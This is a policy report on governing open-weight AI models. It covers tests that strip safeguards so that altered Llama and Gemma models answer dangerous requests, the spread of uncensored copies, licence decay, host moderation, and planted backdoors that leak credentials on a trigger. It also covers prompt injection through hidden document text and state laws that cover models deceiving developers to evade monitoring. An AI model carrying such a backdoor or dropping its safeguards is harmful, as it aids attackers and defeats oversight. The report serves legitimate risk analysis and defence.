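In May 2026, the Financial Times worked with Alice, an AI safety company, to test how easily a model's safeguards could be removed. Its article, which also ran as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), reports that the newspaper removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions on subjects the original had refused to discuss, including one about the lethal dose of the poison ricin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about spreading chlorine gas through a crowded indoor space, wrote code for stealing credit card details, and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the free software the newspaper used, claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's newer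 Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Google replied that all open models face this problem and that its own go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses open models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient protections. GitHub, which hosts Weidmann's software, said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

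None of these replies included a promise to act on the altered copies. Alice had not told the companies about its findings before sharing them with the newspaper. Advance notice would have mattered more for a closed model, because Google and Meta could not fix copies that other people already held.

The test is better evidence that altered models will answer than that their answers would help anyone cause harm, because the lethal dose of ricin is already in the published scientific literature and Llama 3.3 was about a year and a half old.

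Larger tests also found that altered models answer most dangerous prompts. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Alice altered six models and gave each one 110 dangerous prompts. The altered models complied with 96% to 100% of them. One model that had refused every prompt before it was altered complied with all of them afterwards, so thorough refusal training seems to give little protection against the removal of safeguards. Alice sells AI safety services and has an interest in the problem looking serious, but an independent study, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, also found high compliance. The 20 altered models it tested complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered ones.

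### How many altered copies there are

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered with one popular technique for removing safeguards, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched for models altered by any such technique between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies of them. Most repackagers compress a model so that it runs on an ordinary computer.

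Production sped up once software automated the work. People published about 89 altered originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The longer trend is less certain because each study searches differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 altered models on Hugging Face, with new ones rising from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The March 2025 figure is close to the monthly peak that 10a Labs found a year later when counting originals and copies together.

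Models with their safeguards removed have been downloaded many millions of times. Lin and colleagues found an average of 15,461 downloads per altered model, but only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000, so a few popular ones account for much of the total. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used the software to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These figures include repeat and automated downloads, and nobody knows how many people use the models or for what.

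Most altered copies are of models far from the frontier. 10a Labs found that 41% of the copies had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Kimi K3 is at least 350 times larger than these models.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an altered model. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, and the rest as usable for either good or harmful purposes. An AI model did the classifying and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

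### Why licences weaken as models spread

A developer can try to assign responsibility through a licence that lets people use the weights on certain conditions, such as not using the model for surveillance and attaching the same conditions to any version they pass on. If everyone complied, anyone who modified or deployed the model would know which uses were prohibited and would have a duty to avoid them. Meta's Llama licence contains restrictions of this kind.

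A licence mainly influences people who want to follow the rules or whom the developer can find and sue. Someone using an altered model to write malware is unlikely to fit either description. The terms could still guide honest companies, but they often get lost before those companies see them.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly this happens. In October 2025 they collected the records of 2.14 million public model pages on Hugging Face and worked out which models people had made from which others. They then took 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and traced their 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. Each step makes a new model from an old one, for example by further training, compression or merging two models. They used software to check whether each descendant's licence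 still restricted harmful use, and it matched the researchers' own labels on 95% of a sample of 200 licences.

The share of models with visible restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, 35% would still have them after two steps and 20% after three. Suppose Meta publishes a model whose licence bans military use. A hobbyist trains it to write better fiction, someone else merges the result with another model, and a third user compresses the merged model to run on a laptop. After these three steps, a company that downloads the compressed version would have about a one-in-five chance of finding any restriction on harmful use.

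Xu and colleagues also looked at whether an outsider could work out from public records which terms applied. This is impossible if the model's own licence or an ancestor's is missing, or if merged models had conflicting terms that nobody resolved. They defined the "governance horizon" as the step by which no more than 20% of models have clear enough records, and put it at step seven, where 9% of models did.

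The problem begins well before the seventh step. After one step, only 38% of models had clear enough records. The figure sometimes rose above half over the next three steps, then fell steeply. Clear records also do not mean that anyone kept the restrictions. A model whose page openly contradicts its parent's licence still counts as having clear records, because an outsider can see the contradiction.

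Licence restrictions persist better in software. Xu and colleagues scored the licences of packages that depended on strictly licensed Python packages, from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (strict). The average fell to 0.42 after two steps and then roughly levelled off. Python packages list their dependencies in a machine-readable form, while the maker of an altered model has to choose to record its origins. The comparison is loose because the strict software licences concern sharing code, not harmful uses.

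Much of the loss is probably due to carelessness. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that AI-specific licences, which are often meant to prohibit uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the time when someone built a model into an application. Permissive licences usually require only a copy of the licence text and a copyright notice, but people neglect those too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 3.2% of 4,077 models with permissive labels included both.

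Hugging Face could recover some of the missing information. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that would copy a parent's terms to any descendant without them. The rule made no difference when the platform applied it to fewer than half of the models with missing terms, and it worked reliably only when applied to nearly all of them. Many models have no ancestor with clear terms to copy. A second rule did better. It required every model to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default where there was nothing to inherit. At 75% enforcement, this rule moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average, though the simulations ranged from 8 to more than 30.

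That rule would help companies that want to know what they may do with a model. It would also restrict harmless models whose makers wanted no restrictions, and it would not restore any model's refusals. Someone who uploads a model because it no longer refuses requests can enter whatever licence the form requires and still share the model.

### What the hosts forbid and what they check

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Before uploading a model, users must take steps to reduce the risk that others will use it to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror content. ConductAtlas says Hugging Face can suspend accounts and remove any content at its sole discretion. The policy does not appear to ban models merely because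 they no longer refuse requests, which would explain why thousands of such models are openly available.

The checks cover less than the rules do. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, describes a scan for malicious code, whose results users can see before they download a model. The scan protects users from files that would attack their own computers, but a model that will help write ransomware can still pass it.

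Hugging Face argues in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that models are harder to moderate than static content, because foreseeing the harm takes in-depth analysis. This is a fair point, since a moderator can look at an illegal picture and remove it, but has to run a model and prompt it to learn what it will do.

The complaints process suits small problems better than dangerous ones. Anyone can report a model, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that doing so opens a public discussion. That works well enough for a missing licence, but if a model gave usable instructions for making a nerve agent, a public report would advertise the model. Complaints also do not always lead to removal. In July 2025 a journalist sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual deepfakes, and the company removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make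 deepfake porn*.

GitHub mostly hosts code. In a document that eSafety (2026) released, GitHub told the regulator that limits on file size make its site a poor place to store models. It also worried that it could not enforce many of the policies an Australian standard would require, particularly those on misuse of models. GitHub can remove software that strips safeguards, but its reply to the Financial Times suggests that it prefers to leave it up.

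### What happens after a removal

After a host removes a model, other accounts on the same site may still offer copies. 10a Labs found that one account had published 192 altered models, which other accounts had repackaged about 1,800 times. Deleting that account would leave the repackaged versions in place. Another account, which had published 936 repackaged copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs finished collecting data. 10a Labs reports that other copies of those models remain in circulation.

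A host could also have the most effect by acting against repackaging. More than 1,000 people or groups have made altered models, but three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies. Acting against those three would affect far more downloads than pursuing the makers of altered models one by one. The effect might not last, because repackaging is partly automated and someone else could take over.

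Banned models can also move to another site. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Users organised to save the models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Better tracing would help hosts recognise such uploads. The UK AI Security Institute thinks techniques for identifying a model's ancestry could be useful, even though people can evade them with some effort. It expects the main difficulty will be getting distribution platforms to build them in.

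### Storing a model and running one

A website that only stores weights has records of which account uploaded them and how often people download them. A cloud service that runs the model also receives the requests, so it can filter them, keep records and close accounts. Casper and colleagues note that companies serving closed models can check who their customers are, and a cloud service can do the same. The same altered model is therefore much easier to control on a cloud service than on a laptop, if the company running the service chooses to control it.

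Some services have little reason to block harmful requests. Venice.ai sells access to several models that it describes as uncensored. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai commissioned one of them from a well-known maker of altered models, and it also offers an altered version of a small Z.AI model. Venice.ai could still block the worst requests, but customers who pay for a model that doesn't refuse would probably object to a strict filter.

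Hugging Face stores models and also runs them through Spaces, a feature that lets users try a model in a web page. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined popular Spaces for editing images and set up some of its own to see what people asked for. It found that 73% of the requests were sexual, and most of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Some targeted children. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderating their output, although Hugging Face's policy prohibits intimate images made without consent.

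AI Forensics also gave nine leading image models a photo of an AI-generated person and openly asked for a topless version, which seven produced. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically found Spaces able to produce such images, so Hugging Face could probably do the same. The case suggests that a host able to monitor models may not do so, though it involves image editors rather than frontier language models.

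### Whether the law should make hosts act

Australia already puts some duties on hosts. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, warned Hugging Face that Australians were using models from its site to create child sexual exploitation material, including images of real children. Hugging Face then changed its terms to make every account holder responsible for reducing that risk. It must enforce the new terms when it learns of a breach, and if it fails to, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The legal duty is clear, but it depends on what Hugging Face knows, and a host that monitors less will learn of fewer breaches. European regulators may add pressure, since MLex reports that the European Commission is examining concerns about the platform.

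MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, proposes going further by banning open models that fail a US safety assessment. The usual objection is that copies would spread anyway. MacCarthy replies that most people would need a platform like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and US law can reach all of these. MacCarthy expects a ban to push the models into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, which ordinary companies and users would avoid. MacCarthy accepts that services abroad would remain a problem and proposes cooperation with China.

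MacCarthy overstates how much people depend on large platforms. LLaMA spread by torrent in 2023, and a compressed model with 8 billion parameters fits on a memory stick. MacCarthy's argument is much stronger for the largest models. Hardly anyone can run Kimi K3 at home, so most people who wanted an altered K3 would have to use a copy run by someone else. Duties on cloud hosts would therefore help most where the models are most capable. They would help less against a well-funded group that rented the machines and ran the model itself, because the cloud company might not see the requests the group sent to the model.

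*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), however, argues that closing access moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. Because weights are files, they resemble encryption software more than the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Weidmann told NPR about efforts to keep the safeguard-stripping software available even if platforms take down altered models. The Civitai case partly supports the paper's argument, because users saved the banned models before they disappeared. But the users moved them to a site run by another large company that regulators could reach. If both sites had faced the same duty, users would have had to move the models somewhere less convenient.

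Removing altered models would also hinder defenders. NPR reports that these models can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and that police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The worst-case tests that Tse and colleagues recommend also depend on altered copies. Instead of deleting such models, a host could limit them to vetted researchers, much as Anthropic restricts Mythos 5. But vetting takes staff, and independent researchers would probably have the most trouble getting access.

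*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that companies distributing open-weight models commercially bear proportionate legal responsibility for foreseeable harms. That responsibility would fit a paid service like Venice.ai better than a student who uploads a model for free. It would apply whether or not the person who altered the model had become its legal provider. For a site that only stores files, a reasonable minimum would be a private channel for reporting dangerous models and a deadline for answering reports.

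## Companies that run open-weight models on their own systems

Most companies that download an open-weight model want its safeguards to work, but a company that runs its own copy takes over work that a closed model's developer does for its customers. In a Capgemini survey cited in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Cost is part of the reason. Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models.

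### What Microsoft and NVIDIA advise

In October 2026, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, a joint paper for companies that run open-weight models on their own systems. Scovetta (2026) announced the paper in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, describing it as a shared list of risks with accompanying tests and controls.

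A company that runs an open-weight model may have to provide the filters and monitoring that a closed model's developer would run for it, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. For example, if a customer tries to trick an insurer's self-hosted chatbot into revealing other people's claims, the only filter is the one the insurer installed.

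Microsoft and NVIDIA sort the risks into five categories, which they divide into 30 narrower types. The insurer might meet them in these forms:

| Category | Example for an insurer |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model writes code with security holes |
| Data protection | The chatbot reveals a customer's medical claim |
| Content | The chatbot gives dangerous or abusive answers |
| Human and AI interaction | A customer relies on bad advice because the chatbot sounds sure of it |
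| Bias | The model treats similar claims differently |

Some of these risks had no public test when the paper came out. Scale AI, which sells training services for AI models, built new tests, according to its *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026). Each test pairs a request the model should refuse with a similar one it should answer. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of a defence analyst who asks for a summary of public reporting on a chemical plant accident, and then asks how to cause one. A model that refused both requests would look safe but would not help the analyst.

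Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote the guidance, and both sell products that companies need in order to follow it. Microsoft sells servers and security tools, and NVIDIA sells chips. Microsoft's chief executive has boasted of a catalogue of more than 11,000 models, according to Defense One (2026). NVIDIA also looks set to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Because NVIDIA publishes open-weight models itself, it benefits if customers accept that they are responsible for most of the later work.

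The claim about missing controls is still sound. The law firm Cooley, which doesn't sell chips, similarly warns in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that companies running their own models may lack both the technical protections of a hosted service and the provider's promise to cover certain legal losses.

Developers are still responsible for doing their part before release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation approaches they had proposed to account for the added risks of publishing weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Each company that runs these models is therefore left to do testing that the developer could have done once for all of them.

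### Checking where a file came from

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, because no amount of behavioral testing can confirm exactly what model they have. Someone may have altered the file on its way from the developer. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks, so a company that only checks whether the model does its job well may not notice the change.

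The best check that downloaded weights match the developer's release is a cryptographic signature. The developer first runs the weights through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest. Changing even one weight produces a completely different digest, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same digest. The developer then combines the digest with a private key, a number that only it holds, to produce the signature. A company that downloads the model calculates the digest of its own copy and uses the developer's public key, which anyone may have, to check that the signature matches.

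In symbols, the developer publishes a file *m* with the signature σ = Sign(private key, H(*m*)), where H is the hash function. The company receives a file *m*′, which may differ from *m*, and accepts it only if Verify(public key, H(*m*′), σ) succeeds.

Some developers publish only a digest of the model file, without a signature. Checking the digest catches a damaged download, but an attacker who can replace the file on a web page can probably replace the digest beside it. To forge a signature, the attacker would also need the developer's private key. The company still has to get the developer's public key from a source it trusts, or it may check an attacker's file against the attacker's own key.

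A valid signature on a model file proves that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. NVIDIA signs the models in its ready-to-run packages for this purpose, according to NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity*. The signature does not prove that the model is safe. Someone who steals the key can produce valid signatures, and an old version with a known flaw keeps its valid signature even after the developer fixes the flaw in a new version.

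A signature also doesn't show what went into the model. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* studies NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on weights from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to public documentation. NVIDIA's signature on one of these models would be genuine, but a company that heard about a flaw in Qwen would need the documentation to learn that its Nemotron model might share it.

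Many models come without a cryptographic signature, and Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) offers a finer scale, which gives a model 0 if nobody has tracked its origin, 1 if its origin is stated, 2 if its origin is documented and 3 if it is cryptographically signed. A company could use these scores to decide which models may handle sensitive data.

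It makes sense to check a model file's signature before opening it, because developers have often distributed models in the Pickle format, which can run hidden programs as soon as someone loads the file. Researchers at the security company F5 warn that a download site's scan may miss these programs.

### Hidden behaviour that passes ordinary tests

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model. It appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and otherwise the model works normally. Two research teams showed in 2026 that people can plant backdoors in open-weight models.

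The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small Qwen model, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool and the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials. They concluded that if a company ran such a model, "almost nothing you run today would notice." In a separate study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe changed about 0.02% of a model's parameters to plant a lasting backdoor in the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned.

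Ordinary tests miss backdoors because testers do not know the trigger. If each test question has a probability *p* of containing the trigger by chance, the probability of encountering it at least once in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the trigger would appear in one question in a billion, a company that ran a million tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

A signature check works much better against an outsider who alters a published model. Changing even 0.02% of the parameters changes the digest, so the company can detect the alteration without knowing what it does. But the check can't detect a backdoor that the developer, or someone on its staff, planted before signing. F5's researchers point out that users have no guarantee that nobody tampered with the training.

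The remaining defence is to limit what the model can do. A company can keep passwords out of the model's reach so that it can't leak them, and can reduce the damage from a leak by blocking the model from sending data to unfamiliar network addresses. These limits work whether or not anyone has found the backdoor, but they also make the model less useful, since companies often want it to read their files and operate their software.

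### A hospital group with its own model

A hypothetical group of five hospitals downloads an open-weight model in March. Its engineers check the model's signature, fine-tune the model on past discharge letters (the summaries that patients take home) and run it on rented servers. Doctors use it to draft new letters, which they then correct.

The group is now a modifier as well as a deployer, which can bring legal duties in the European Union. The developer's signature doesn't match the fine-tuned file, so the group has to sign its own version and record which original it came from. It must also guard that file more carefully than the original, because the model may have memorised details from patients' letters during fine-tuning. RAND recommends isolating weight storage and regularly scanning the systems that manage the weights for vulnerabilities.

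The group could divide the six duties like this:

| Duty | Who has it | What the job involves |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for misuse | Head of security operations | Reviews logs for odd requests and for staff looking up patients they are not treating |
| Receiving flaw reports | Clinical software manager | Reads reports from doctors and outside researchers, and follows the developer's notices |
| Repairing safeguards | Lead machine-learning engineer | Updates the filters, and fine-tunes and tests a replacement model when one is needed |
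| Withdrawing access | Chief medical information officer, with a deputy on call | Can switch the model off at any hour without asking permission |
| Warning users | Patient safety officer | Tells doctors what went wrong and which letters to check again |
| Reporting to authorities | Compliance officer | Decides whether to report an incident, and to whom |

Some companies that own the servers are poorly placed to take on the first duty because they deliberately keep themselves from seeing what customers do. CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, lets customers hold their own encryption keys and decide when its support staff may have access. It also plans to protect data while the chips are processing it. This is good for patients' privacy, but it leaves the hospital group to monitor how the model is used.

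The group's usual tests of the letters would not show whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals, so the engineer needs a separate set of safety tests. Those tests need to include legitimate requests that the model should still fulfil, such as summarising the notes of a patient who took an overdose.

### When nobody has the job of replacing the model

In October the developer announces a flaw that lets text hidden in a document make the model ignore its instructions. The hospitals are exposed because they feed the model referral letters from outside. The developer publishes new weights that fix the problem.

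Suppose the group had defined the engineer's job as maintaining the filters and never mentioned replacing the model. The software manager would see the notice and pass it on. The engineer would block the hidden text that the developer gave as an example, which is a sensible first step. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend controls that a company can update quickly, because new weights may arrive well after a new threat. They also warn that attackers may read the same notice.

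The work then stops because the new weights have not been fine-tuned on the group's discharge letters, and nobody has the time or budget to repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. The server company installs its usual updates, which do not change the model. The doctors notice nothing wrong. Six weeks later, someone rewords the hidden text, the filter misses it, and the model leaves a drug allergy out of a letter, even though everyone in the group has done their assigned job.

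Downloaded weights stay fixed until the business changes them. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* presents this as an advantage because a supplier's update can disrupt work that a company has tested against hundreds of its own cases. Hospitals have good reason to value that stability, but someone has to decide when the danger of keeping the old version outweighs the disruption of replacing it.

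If the engineer had been responsible for replacing the model, the filter would have served as a temporary safeguard during the rest of the work. The engineer would have confirmed from the group's records that the flaw affected the version it was running, downloaded the new weights, checked their signature, repeated the fine-tuning and run the saved tests. If the filter looked too weak, the medical information officer could have suspended the service in the meantime, and the doctors would have gone back to writing letters themselves.

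Even the first of those steps can be difficult. If the group had started from a copy that someone else had merged or compressed, it might not know whether the announcement applied. Cisco notes that the industry has no consistent definition of when one model derives from another, which makes it harder to tell whom a flaw affects.

The developer may also publish no fix or abandon the model. The hospital group would then need a different model, ideally one chosen in advance. TechRadar's *Five questions to test whether an AI stack is truly under your control*, an opinion piece by the founder of an AI company, recommends that every critical part of an AI system have an owner, a way to receive updates and a credible substitute.

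It is unclear how many companies have assigned anyone to replace a model. Capgemini's figure for executives who plan to use more open-weight models is a poor guide to how many have planned for the models' upkeep. Banks may be better prepared than hospitals, because bank supervisors already publish guidance on managing the risks of models. NIST lists one such handbook, which a US banking regulator issued in 2021, among the references for its AI guidance.

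## United States law and the voluntary federal review

If the hospital group with the faulty discharge letters were American, the country's main laws on frontier AI would not require it to file a report. California and New York put duties on the companies that train the largest models, while the federal government mostly asks companies for voluntary cooperation.

### The executive order of 2 June

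President Trump signed an order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Its main provisions concern a "covered frontier model", but the text contains no definition that a developer could apply (AGORA, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross it. A developer can ask officials about its own model but cannot check their answer against a public rule. The test covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model a covered one.

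A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days therefore end before the public release, possibly well before it. For example, if a developer planned to release a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's access could start on 1 September. Officials had 60 days to design this review, so it did not exist when Fable 5 came out.

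Trump also ordered a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to set up within 30 days with help from AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm the ones people find and decide which patches are most urgent. This could help defenders now that models find flaws so quickly. But the clearinghouse covers ordinary software, and the order doesn't assign anyone to receive reports of jailbreaks like the one Amazon found.

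The review is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using that section of the order to create a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. The government kept its other legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to force Fable 5 offline. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions, and that a classified threshold would let them widen or narrow the review without telling the public. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer could reasonably worry about declining a review.

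### The unpublished framework

The White House showed companies the finished framework for the review on 4 August and decided not to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

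Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from unnamed people. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that limited which employees could use it and kept detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they planned to release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems. Officials from several parts of the government would take part, with no single office in charge, so a developer that disputed a finding might again have nobody to settle the matter.

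The framework exempts open-weight models and explicitly says that no part of it should be read as restricting open models that are already public. TechCentral.ie suggests the exemption is probably meant to help the United States compete with China. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy gave a more practical explanation in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. A source told Axios that companies take part to keep the government's favor, which China does not care about.

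This explains why the review would not reach Moonshot, but not why American companies that publish weights are exempt, since they have as much reason as Anthropic to stay on good terms with the government. A review before release would also help most with open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix other people's copies afterwards.

Martijn Rasser, of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, objected that the United States still lacks a predictable process set by statute, and that a voluntary framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials at the August meeting said they were considering extending the review to open-weight models, which are currently exempt.

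### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are much easier to examine because both are public. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a frontier developer is a person or company that trained one. A large frontier developer is one that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

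Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident". Both laws define this as any of the following:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

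A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

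The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and fines.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
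| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Only large frontier developers can face these fines, although smaller ones have the same duty to report incidents. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's fines would have been ten times higher, but an amendment in March 2026 brought them closer to California's.

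A first report needs only the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The public will learn even less, because both states keep the reports confidential and publish only anonymous annual summaries. California's first summary is due from January 2027 and New York's a year later.

Both laws address the other duties only slightly. Every frontier developer must give the public a way to contact it when it releases a model, but it does not have to reply. Moonshot's general support address would probably be enough. In New York, a large developer must also give the state three named contacts for official questions. Neither law directly requires a developer to watch for misuse, repair a safeguard, withdraw a model or warn its users.

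Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. This could make some voluntary promises enforceable. If a company promised in its framework to close accounts linked to weapons development but left them open, the attorney general could seek a fine. The company writes the framework, though, and a vague one would be harder to violate.

### Stolen weights and altered copies

Under either law, a developer must report stolen weights only if the theft has led to death or injury or the incident qualifies in some other way, for example because the thief has caused a catastrophe. In the earlier example of weights stolen over a weekend, the developer could tell the state but would not have to. The 24-hour deadline applies only to an incident that already counts as a critical safety incident, so it would not apply if the thief were about to use the model against a hospital but had not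 yet hurt anyone.

A model that copied out its own weights by deceiving its developer might fall under the deception rule, but an ordinary theft by a person would not. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights, so a company that didn't follow its own framework could be fined. But the state might never find out, because the company doesn't have to report the theft.

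SB 53 gives some protection to employees who assess or manage critical safety risks at a frontier developer. The developer cannot punish them for telling state or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public safety if they have reasonable cause to believe it stems from a catastrophic risk. An engineer in such a role who thought a stolen model posed this kind of danger could therefore report it even if the company chose not to.

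Neither law covers most people who modify a released model. Suppose a developer publishes a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a hobbyist uses another 10²⁰ to remove its refusals. The altered model is probably still a frontier model, because its operation count includes the original training. But the hobbyist used a millionth of the threshold, and so does not appear to be a frontier developer. A company that used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to retrain the same model would be a frontier developer.

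The original developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", but neither law settles whether a copy altered by a third party is still the developer's model. As a result, there might be nobody clearly required to report an injury caused with such a copy.

Neither law puts reporting duties on hosts or deployers unless they are also frontier developers, as Google is. Both states accept reports from the public, so Hugging Face or the hospital group could file one voluntarily. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) expects SB 53 to affect business users of AI through their suppliers' contracts, which may include stronger security terms and quicker notice of incidents. A company that simply downloads Kimi K3 has no such contract with Moonshot.

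The laws also cover open-weight models, because publishing a model for others to use, change or copy counts as deploying it. They do not exclude foreign companies. If Moonshot's K3 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the company would have duties in New York from January for any use of the model there. New York could fine Moonshot only if its revenue were high enough, and the state's attorney general might struggle to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

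### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but had not by early December 2026. The attempts so far have come from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override state law. Neither step repealed either law.

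The FRONTIER Act is the bill most likely to affect the California and New York laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. It covers developers that train models above the same 10²⁶ threshold. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the two state laws. States could still have made rules for deployers and users.

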